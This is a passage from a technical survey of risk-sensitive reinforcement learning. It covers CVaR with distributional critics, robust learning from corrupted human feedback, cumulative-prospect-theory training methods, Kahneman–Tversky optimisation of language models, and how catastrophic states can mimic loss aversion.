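An apparently simpler approach is to use a distributional critic and, in every state, pick the action whose predicted distribution of future returns has the highest CVaR. According to Muni and colleagues, Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that agents of this kind may optimise neither the static nor the nested objective. Will Dabney and colleagues introduced this kind of action choice in 2018, but *Beyond CVaR* (2025) points out that they did not analyse the resulting policies. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes predictions of the full return distribution as a way to optimise a static objective, but Lim and Malik's result implies that predictions alone are not enough.

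For example, an agent with a risk level of 50% can take a certain reward of 2.5 or enter a lottery. Half the time, the lottery gives a reward of 10. Otherwise, the agent reaches a state where it chooses between a cautious option, which yields 2 or 4 with equal probability, and a gamble, which yields 0 or 10 with equal probability.

| Plan | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
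| Lottery, then the cautious option | 3 | 2 |
| Lottery, then the gamble | **5** | 0 |

In the later state, the cautious option has a CVaR of 2 and the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the agent will choose the cautious option there. At the start, the critic therefore predicts returns of 2, 4 or 10 from the lottery. Their CVaR is 3, which exceeds the sure 2.5, so the agent enters the lottery. It follows the middle plan, which is not the best under either objective, because it makes its first choice using the CVaR of the whole return distribution, as the static objective does, but recomputes CVaR from the later state for its second choice, as the nested objective does.

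Lim and Malik fix this by setting one threshold at the start and tracking what remains of it, as the exact methods do. The agent picks the action with the smallest predicted shortfall. With a threshold of 10, the cautious option falls short by 7 on average and the gamble by 5, so the agent now gambles and gets the best static CVaR. With a threshold of 4, the average shortfalls are 1 and 2, so the agent would still be cautious. Both thresholds are valid medians of the returns 2, 4 and 10, so the agent's choice depends on which one it starts with.

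The guarantee applies only if some Markov policy is optimal for the static CVaR. That is true in this example, but not when the best action in a state depends on past rewards. The critic then has to take the remaining threshold as an input during training. The practical evidence for the repair is also weak. Mead and colleagues, and Luo and Delage, both cite the policy-mixing study as finding that the repair performs poorly compared with policy gradients. Greenberg and colleagues found that blindness to success affects distributional agents too.

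### Tail objectives with human feedback

All these methods assume that the agent observes its rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of episodes, and the agent infers a reward function that explains their choices. Earlier work combined such feedback with static and nested versions of both CVaR and percentile measures, but assumed that the comparisons were honest, if noisy. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study static CVaR when an adversary can reverse some of the comparisons.

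A tail objective makes false answers more harmful. At a risk level of 5%, each of the worst episodes counts twenty times as much as it does in the mean, and so does any error in its inferred reward. In Ni and Lai's setting, a person compares each new episode with one fixed reference episode, and an adversary reverses at most $C$ of the $K$ answers. A reversed answer does the most damage when it concerns episode features the agent knows little about. The algorithm therefore gives such comparisons less weight, which it sets before the answer arrives. It then plans with the most favourable reward function still consistent with the data.

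Their theorem bounds the regret, which is the total gap in CVaR between the best policy and the policies used over all $K$ episodes. If the transition probabilities are known, the regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{d\,C}{\kappa\,\alpha},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $d$ is the number of reward features, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly a difference in reward affects the answers. Compared with a risk-neutral objective, a 5% risk level multiplies the cost of ordinary noise by about 4.5 and the cost of false answers by 20.

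Learning the transition probabilities adds another term proportional to $1/\alpha$. Suppose a return is 0 with probability 2% and 1 otherwise. If the agent believes that probability is 1%, its estimate of the mean is off by only 0.01, but its estimate of the 5% CVaR is 0.8 instead of 0.6.

The theorem assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, that the agent knows an upper limit on the number of false answers, and that it can solve each planning problem exactly. These are strong assumptions for a language model.

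The experiments measured average regret over ten trials on a synthetic two-step problem with nine possible first choices, two reward features and a risk level of 20%. The adversary reversed 20 of 6,000 answers, using four strategies.

| Transition probabilities | Weighted comparisons | Equal weights, allowing for corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Unknown | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

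Weighting therefore cuts regret by about half when the transitions are known and by about 40% when they are not. A third method, which ignored the possibility of corruption, sometimes had lower regret than either. However, its confidence sets became unreliable, and with 80 reversed answers they excluded the truth at some point in every trial. In this small problem, the robust method's clearest advantage is that its stated uncertainty remains valid, which matters most to someone who relies on it to decide whether a policy is safe to use.

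## Training a policy for cumulative prospect theory

The CPT value is harder to optimise than CVaR. An agent that maximises CVaR can learn from its worst episodes alone, but under CPT the credit for an episode depends on how its return ranks among all the others and whether it is above or below the reference point. The CPT value of the return also has no Bellman equation, and the best policy may have to be randomised. The first training method avoided these problems by treating the CPT value as a black box.

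### Shifting all the parameters at once

Prashanth and colleagues use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates a slope from two noisy measurements. With $\theta$ as the policy's parameters, one update has four steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for every parameter to get a direction $\Delta$ whose entries are +1 or −1.
2. Run $m$ episodes with the parameters $\theta + h\Delta$ and another $m$ with $\theta - h\Delta$, where $h$ is a small number.
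3. Compute the CPT value of each batch from its sorted returns. Call the results $C_+$ and $C_-$.
4. Add $a\,(C_+ - C_-)/(2h\Delta_i)$ to each parameter $\theta_i$, where $a$ is the step size, and keep the result within fixed bounds.

Suppose the true slopes for two parameters are 3 and 1. If the two coins agree, the estimated slopes are 4 and 4. If they disagree, the estimates are 2 and −2. Each case occurs half the time, so the estimates average 3 and 1. An update takes two batches of episodes no matter how many parameters the policy has, but every other parameter adds noise to each estimate. Even with exact scores, the variance of an estimate is the sum of the squares of the other slopes.

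The CPT estimates are also biased, because the weighting curve is nonlinear and a finite batch gives only approximate probabilities. SPSA divides this bias by $2h$, and $h$ has to shrink during training, so the batches must grow. If $h$ shrinks like $n^{-c}$ and the batch size grows like $n^{\nu}$, where $n$ counts the updates, convergence requires $c < \nu\eta/2$. (The paper prints this inequality reversed.) For Tversky and Kahneman's gains curve, $\eta$ is 0.61. At the paper's setting of $c = 0.101$, the batch must then grow slightly faster than $n^{0.33}$, or about tenfold over the first thousand updates. Under these conditions, and if the CPT value varies smoothly with the parameters, the policy converges to points where the slope is zero or a bound on the parameters blocks further improvement.

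In 2015, Prashanth and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic lights. They compared each driver's delay with the delay under fixed-timing lights and counted a shorter delay as a gain. The objective was the average CPT value over all routes, weighted by each route's share of the traffic. They trained one controller on this objective, a second on the same value function with true probabilities, and a third on the average delay. They updated each controller 200 times, then tested it in 100 runs.

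The first controller had the highest CPT values, followed by the second and then the third. The fixed-timing lights scored −46.14. The experiment is evidence that SPSA can improve a CPT score on one road network. No drivers rated the result, so we don't know whether they would have preferred it.

### The slope of the CPT value

Lepel and Barakat derive a policy gradient that uses each episode's actions as well as its score. The derivation starts by writing the CPT value as an area:

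$$\mathrm{CPT}(G)=\int_0^\infty w^+\big(\Pr(v(G)>x)\big)\,dx-\int_0^\infty w^-\big(\Pr(-v(G)>x)\big)\,dx .$$

This formula divides the value into thin slices and weights each slice by the distorted probability of exceeding it. The result equals the earlier sum over outcomes.

Take the gains first. By the chain rule, the slope of each slice's weight is the slope of the weighting curve times the slope of the probability. With $z$ again standing for an episode's summed gradient of log-probabilities, the likelihood-ratio formula gives

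$$\nabla \Pr(v(G)>x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf 1\{v(G)>x\}\,z\big].$$

An episode contributes to every slice up to its own value and to none above it. Adding up the slices gives

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CPT}(G)=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(G)\,z\big],\qquad \phi(G)=\int_0^{v(G)} (w^+)'\big(\Pr(v(G')>x)\big)\,dx \ \text{ for a gain},$$

where $G'$ is the return of an independent episode under the same policy. For a loss, $\phi$ has a minus sign, runs up to $-v(G)$ and uses the slope of $w^-$. The agent can therefore run REINFORCE with $\phi(G)$ in place of the return. With undistorted probabilities the slope is 1 everywhere, and $\phi(G)$ is simply $v(G)$.

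The earlier example of randomising shows how much this changes. The agent chooses between a sure 1 and a 5% chance of 4, with $w^+(p)=\sqrt p$ and returns at face value. If it gambles 20% of the time, its return exceeds 0 with probability 0.81 and exceeds 1 with probability 0.01. The slopes of $w^+$ at these probabilities are 0.556 and 5. A return of 1 therefore counts as 0.556, and a return of 4 counts as 0.556 + 3·5 = 15.6. The slope of the prospect-theoretic value with respect to the probability of gambling is 0.05·15.6 − 0.556 = 0.22, so the agent should gamble more often.

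If the agent always gambles, the return of 4 is less rare and counts as only 8.9, while a return of 1 would count as 2.2. The slope is then −1.8, so training moves the agent back towards the sure reward. The slope is zero when the agent gambles about 34% of the time, which is the optimum found earlier.

### Weights for five returns

The probabilities in $\phi$ are unknown, so the agent estimates them from sorted returns. Suppose five episodes return −4, −1, 2, 5 and 10, and the agent uses Tversky and Kahneman's curves with a reference point of 0.

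| Return | Value $v$ | Share of episodes with at least this gain or loss | Slope of the curve there | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −7.62 | 20% | 0.76 | −5.50 |
| −1 | −2.25 | 40% | 0.63 | −1.41 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 60% | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 4.12 | 40% | 0.50 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 7.59 | 20% | 0.63 | 4.37 |

The entry for 10 is the sum of three terms: 0.56·1.84 for the value that all three gains reach, 0.50·(4.12 − 1.84) for the part that only the two larger gains reach, and 0.63·(7.59 − 4.12) for the part that only the largest reaches. The agent then multiplies each $\phi$ by that episode's $z$ and averages the results.

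All the slopes in the table are below 1, although the curve is meant to give rare events extra weight. This is because a batch of five episodes cannot represent anything rarer than 20%. At a probability of 1%, the slope for gains is 3.1, so the batch must be larger before exceptional episodes get the extra credit that CPT assigns them.

Lepel and Barakat measured the resulting bias in a small problem whose weighting curve strongly favours the best 10% of outcomes. The optimal policy picks one of the options 80% of the time. Over 100 training runs per batch size, policies trained with small batches picked that option too rarely, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size.

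The guarantees assume that returns have bounded values, that the policy varies smoothly with its parameters, and that the slope of each weighting curve changes at a limited rate. Estimating the gradient to within $\varepsilon$ then takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, and this number grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters. Reaching a point where the gradient's magnitude is at most $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes in total.

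Tversky and Kahneman's curves violate the last assumption because they are infinitely steep at probabilities of 0 and 1. The estimator can reach both extremes. If it sorts one batch and scores another, an episode whose return exceeds every sorted return gets an infinite weight. If every return is a gain, the slice that all episodes share also gets an infinite weight. The second case is harmless when the lowest gain is guaranteed, because the slice then adds the same constant to every episode and the agent can drop it like a baseline.

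Lepel and Barakat suggest cutting off the ends of the curve and stretching the rest to fit:

$$w_\epsilon(p)=\frac{w\big(\epsilon+(1-2\epsilon)p\big)-w(\epsilon)}{w(1-\epsilon)-w(\epsilon)} .$$

Modifying the weighting curve makes the theory apply but weakens the overweighting of rare outcomes that distinguishes CPT. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a gain that occurs once in a thousand episodes has a weight of 0.35%, compared with 1.4% on the original curve. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.001 keeps the curve closer to the original but raises the number of episodes the theory requires several hundredfold.

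### How the gradient compares with SPSA

Lepel and Barakat compared SPSA with the policy gradient on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9 cells. On a grid of side $n$, the agent received a penalty of $1/n$ for each step and $2/n$ for trying to leave the grid. The episode ended on the diagonal, where every cell gave the same expected reward but some were riskier than others. They tuned the step sizes of both methods and ran each method ten times per grid. SPSA performed worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient's performance did not decline.

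Noise in SPSA's gradient estimates explains the result. A policy that stores four action preferences per cell has 36, 100 and 324 parameters on the three grids. For a gradient of fixed length, the total variance from the random direction grows in proportion to the number of parameters minus one, so it is about nine times as large on the biggest grid as on the smallest. It would be far larger for a neural network with a million parameters. SPSA remains useful when a system has only a few adjustable settings and the designer cannot compute gradients of its action probabilities.

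Two of the paper's other experiments provide weaker evidence about CPT than they seem to. In the first, an agent chose between a sure 2 and an equal chance of 5 or 0, and then between the same amounts as losses. The CPT agent took the sure gain but gambled on the loss, and Lepel and Barakat write that expected utility cannot reproduce both choices. But the value function they used reproduces both with the true probabilities. It gives the sure gain 1.52 and the gamble 1.31, and for losses it gives the sure loss −3.79 and the gamble −3.28.

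In the second experiment, a grid contained a cell that gave a reward of a million with probability 1% and −1,000 otherwise. The CPT agent sought it out more than an agent with exponential utility did. But the cell's average reward is 9,010, so the experiment does not distinguish CPT from maximising the mean.

### Distorting the odds at every step

Another approach changes the objective so that a Bellman equation exists again. Kun Lin and Steven Marcus developed it in 2013 for known models. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, turned it into a learning method. For rewards, the value of an action is

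$$Q(s,a)=\mathrm{CPT}\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

where the CPT formula treats the uncertain next state as a gamble. (Their printed equation averages over next states before it applies CPT, which would leave nothing to distort when the immediate cost is certain. Their algorithm distorts the sampled next states, as here.)

This nested score can be very different from the CPT value of the return. Suppose an agent wins 100 if ten steps all succeed, and each succeeds with probability 90%. The overall chance is 35%, and Tversky and Kahneman's probability-weighting curve barely changes it, so with money at face value the prize is worth about 34. The nested version applies the curve at every step, which turns each 90% into 71%. The chance of success then shrinks to 3.3%, and the prize is worth 3.3.

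Unlike a static CPT objective, applying the value function at every step makes the value of even a certain reward depend on how long it takes to arrive. A sure gain of 10 shrinks with delay, to 7.6 after one application and 5.9 after two. Delay makes a sure loss of 10 worse, since it counts as −17 after one application and −27 after two.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues argue that each sweep of the equation shrinks errors by the factor $\gamma$, which would guarantee convergence. This holds if the value function's slope never exceeds 1, but their stated conditions do not ensure that. At a loss of 10, Tversky and Kahneman's value function has a slope of 1.5, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a sweep can enlarge a small error by 35%.

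Their experiments left out the factor of 2.25 for losses. All costs were also positive and passed through the curves for gains, so the tests involved no asymmetry between gains and losses. An agent crossed a grid with four obstacles costing 10, 20, 30 and 40, and each move had a 10% chance of going astray. The table gives the average number of visits per run over 100 runs.

| Method | Obstacle 1 | Obstacle 2 | Obstacle 3 | Obstacle 4 |
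|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPT, temporal-difference version | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 |
| CPT, actor-critic version | 1.87 | 0.13 | 1.42 | 0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 29.82 | 2.81 | 4.55 | 0 |

The gap is too large for the objective alone to explain. Ordinary Q-learning should minimise the average cost, yet it visited a high-cost cell thirty times per run and had a higher total cost than the CPT agents in most runs, so it had probably not finished learning. The CPT agents also had an advantage in training because they tried each action several times from the same state and continued from the lowest-cost result, which requires a simulator that can return to a given state.

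Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, distort the future reward that the agent perceives but not the transition probabilities. Their curve exaggerates gains and shrinks losses relative to a reference point, which is the opposite of loss aversion. They prove that learning converges to equilibria. If such a curve is steep enough, the Bellman equation can have several solutions, so the result may depend on where learning starts.

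*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) uses Q-learning to estimate the ordinary payoffs of strategies in repeated games, and applies CPT only when the agent chooses among those strategies.

### Reacting to surprises

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a utility function $u$ to each temporal-difference error, or surprise:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,u\big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big).$$

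Learning settles where the transformed surprises average zero. In the workshop with two days left, running the machine fast leads to a target of 8 or 4 with equal probability. If bad surprises count double, the value of running fast settles where $8-Q = 2(Q-4)$, so $Q$ is 5.33. Running slowly is worth a certain 6, so the two speeds are no longer tied and slow is valued more.

This objective is also nested, but apart from discounting, a guaranteed reward of 10 is worth 10 however many steps away it is. Shen and colleagues prove convergence for values stored in tables if the slope of $u$ stays between two positive limits. Power functions violate this condition near zero and for large surprises, so the designer has to adjust them there.

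A curved $u$ can imitate probability weighting without a separate weighting curve. If $u(x)$ is $x^2/2$ for good surprises and $-x^2$ for bad ones, an agent facing a 10% chance of a good outcome behaves as if the chance were 19%, and it treats a 90% chance as 68%. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve for gains gives 19% and 71%.

Shen and colleagues fitted the model to 30 people who each played 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round, the player chose three times how much to stake on a stock, from 0 to 3 euros. Bold play led to the path with the best average, 90 per round, while cautious play led to an average loss of 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the best path, six followed the cautious one, and seven had no clear preference. The model scored 500 below ordinary Q-learning on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters (lower is better). A version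 that transformed the rewards instead of the surprises scored only 23 below ordinary Q-learning. In brain scans taken during the game, the model's values for the chosen actions correlated with activity in several regions, while the values from ordinary Q-learning did not.

The data support a nonlinear response to surprises, but its link to prospect theory is weaker. For most participants, the best-fitting $u$ flattened out for both large gains and large losses. CPT's value function has the same shape, but applying that shape to surprises makes small probabilities count for less, whereas CPT's weighting curves make them count for more. In the model, loss aversion also looks the same as learning faster after bad news, since both give negative surprises a larger multiplier.

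### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation of language models

In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues applied prospect theory to training language models. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), trains on single responses that people have labelled good or bad, whereas direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual alternative, needs pairs of responses to the same prompt.

For a response $y$ to a prompt $q$, KTO defines the reward $\rho$ as the logarithm of how much more likely the response has become since training began:

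$$\rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|q)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|q)} .$$

The reference point $\rho_0$ is an estimate of the average of this reward over the model's own responses. Training then maximises the average of

$$\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(b(\rho-\rho_0)\big)\ \text{ for good responses},\qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(b(\rho_0-\rho)\big)\ \text{ for bad ones},$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function, $b$ sets its steepness, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are weights.

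| Part of prospect theory | In KTO |
|---|---|
| Reference point | Kept, but it moves with the model |
| Diminishing sensitivity | Kept, with a logistic curve instead of a power |
| Loss aversion | Optional, through the two weights, which are equal by default |
| Probability weighting | Dropped |
| Scoring a whole gamble by ranked outcomes | Dropped, since each response has its own score |

KTO is therefore closer to an expected utility with a reference point than to CPT. Lepel and Barakat consider the missing probability distortion a limit on KTO's power. Because of the logistic curve, responses far from the reference point hardly influence training. When $b(\rho-\rho_0)$ is −4, the slope is about a fourteenth of its maximum. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also cause the model to ignore correct examples that are hard to learn.

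Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In a later comparison, Yu Meng and colleagues, who introduced the rival method SimPO in 2024, found that KTO scored lower than DPO in all four of their set-ups on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark. In 2025 Ethayarajh and others proposed "humanline" variants of KTO and similar methods, which put probability distortion back into the objective. They reported that these variants could match methods that generate new responses during training, even when trained on previously collected data.

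### What the designer still has to supply

All the CPT methods above take the reference point and the curves as given. Lepel and Barakat give the example of a patient whose pain falls from 7 to 5 on a ten-point scale. If the patient regards 5 as normal, the treatment removes the whole loss, which is worth 4.1 with Tversky and Kahneman's value function. If the patient regards 3 as normal, the same two-point drop is worth 3.5. Training a treatment policy with the wrong reference point will therefore give improvements a different weight from the one the patient gives them.

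The reference point also changes the scale on which the designer measures success. When Lepel and Barakat trained agents to trade Bitcoin, a lower reference point produced higher CPT scores because more outcomes counted as gains. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same reference point and curves. To compare several reference points, a designer should look at the return distributions instead.

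The other parameters vary too. Lepel and Barakat cite a survey of 53 countries in which the estimates differed with economic conditions and culture, and probability weighting also differed between men and women. A system for many users could fit the parameters to each person, but the weighting curve depends most on rare events, which are the hardest to ask about. A sensible check is to train with several plausible sets of parameters and see whether the policy changes.

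Local optima are also a problem, because the value function and the weighting curves add nonlinearity to an objective that already had several peaks. In a small traffic problem, the risk-neutral route was also a local optimum of the risk-averse objective. Lepel and Barakat rewarded the agent for trying varied actions early in training, and on the larger grid they first trained it to maximize the mean return.

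The tests of static CPT objectives are also small in scale. *Deep CPT-RL* (2021) extended the approach to deep reinforcement learning, in the hope that attention to rare events would prevent catastrophes in unfamiliar settings. Lepel and Barakat's more recent experiments cover grids, a home battery, a trading simulation and a pole-balancing task. They show that the gradient method can be run with continuous states and actions, but not how it behaves with as large a network or as many rare failures as a deployed system would have.

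### When maximising reward looks like prospect theory

*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that agents that only maximise expected discounted reward can look loss-averse if their environment contains an irreversible disaster. This is a reason for caution about learning the curves from people's behaviour.

In Chen's model, the state is a single number, such as wealth, and the process ends in catastrophe when that number reaches zero. The reward is the change in wealth. In one example, a safe action adds 1, while a risky one adds 24 with probability 65% and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, but the best policy takes the safe action in the 30 states nearest zero, because a loss there would end the process and prevent any future gains.

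When wealth tends to shrink, the pattern reverses. Here the safe action loses 16, and the risky one gains 30 with probability 40% and otherwise loses 50, for an average loss of 18. The best policy gambles in the 16 states nearest zero, because only a win there can postpone the disaster. Chen found gambling next to the boundary in all 69 shrinking environments tested.

Chen also computes a counterpart of the loss-aversion factor, defined as the fall in the value of the state after a loss divided by its rise after a win. Far from the boundary, the value lies below its ceiling by a gap that shrinks by some factor $k$ with each win. If wins and losses are equally large, each loss multiplies the gap by $1/k$, and the Bellman equation gives

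$$\gamma\Big(p\,k+\frac{1-p}{k}\Big)=1,\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{1/k-1}{1-k}=\frac1k ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a win. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the ratio is 1.55 at $p = 0.55$, 2.14 at $p = 0.65$ and 4.34 at $p = 0.8$. The middle figure is close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25, although the agent has no aversion to losses.

The resemblance to loss aversion is limited. The ratio leaves out the immediate reward, and far from the boundary the agent always takes the risky action, so its choices there show no loss aversion. Chen warns against reading the ratio as the psychological parameter, and the model produces neither probability weighting nor a reference point. In the shrinking example, CPT with the median parameters favors the opposite choice, valuing the sure loss at −25.8 and the risky action at −29.1.

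Still, the result makes it harder to infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose an observer sees only decisions made close to the boundary in the growing environment. A CPT agent that measures each step from its current wealth scores the gamble at −7.9 and the safe step at 1, so it plays safe, as the risk-neutral agent does. The observer could tell the two agents apart only with data from further away, where the CPT agent keeps refusing the gamble and the risk-neutral agent starts to accept it.

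Mistaking a response to circumstances for a fixed loss aversion would matter in practice. Someone who refuses good bets because a loss would mean missing the rent may accept them once they have savings. An assistant that had learned a fixed loss aversion from the earlier choices would keep refusing them on the person's behalf. If its model of the world also included the danger of missing the rent, it would count that danger twice.

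A few choices are not enough to identify a person's value and probability-weighting functions, even when no outcome is catastrophic. For example, accepting a sure 37 in place of a 50% chance of 100 is consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's functions, but also with undistorted probabilities and a value function of $x^{0.70}$. Separating the two explanations requires choices at several probabilities and several prizes.

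An observer should therefore vary the odds, the amounts and the distance from ruin independently, and include one-off gambles too small to affect anything later. Measured loss aversion seems to depend on circumstances, so an estimate from one setting is weak evidence about what the same person would want in another. Chen cites an experiment in which changing the range of gains and losses on offer moved the estimate from below 1 to well above 2, and two recent meta-analyses that found a similar dependence.
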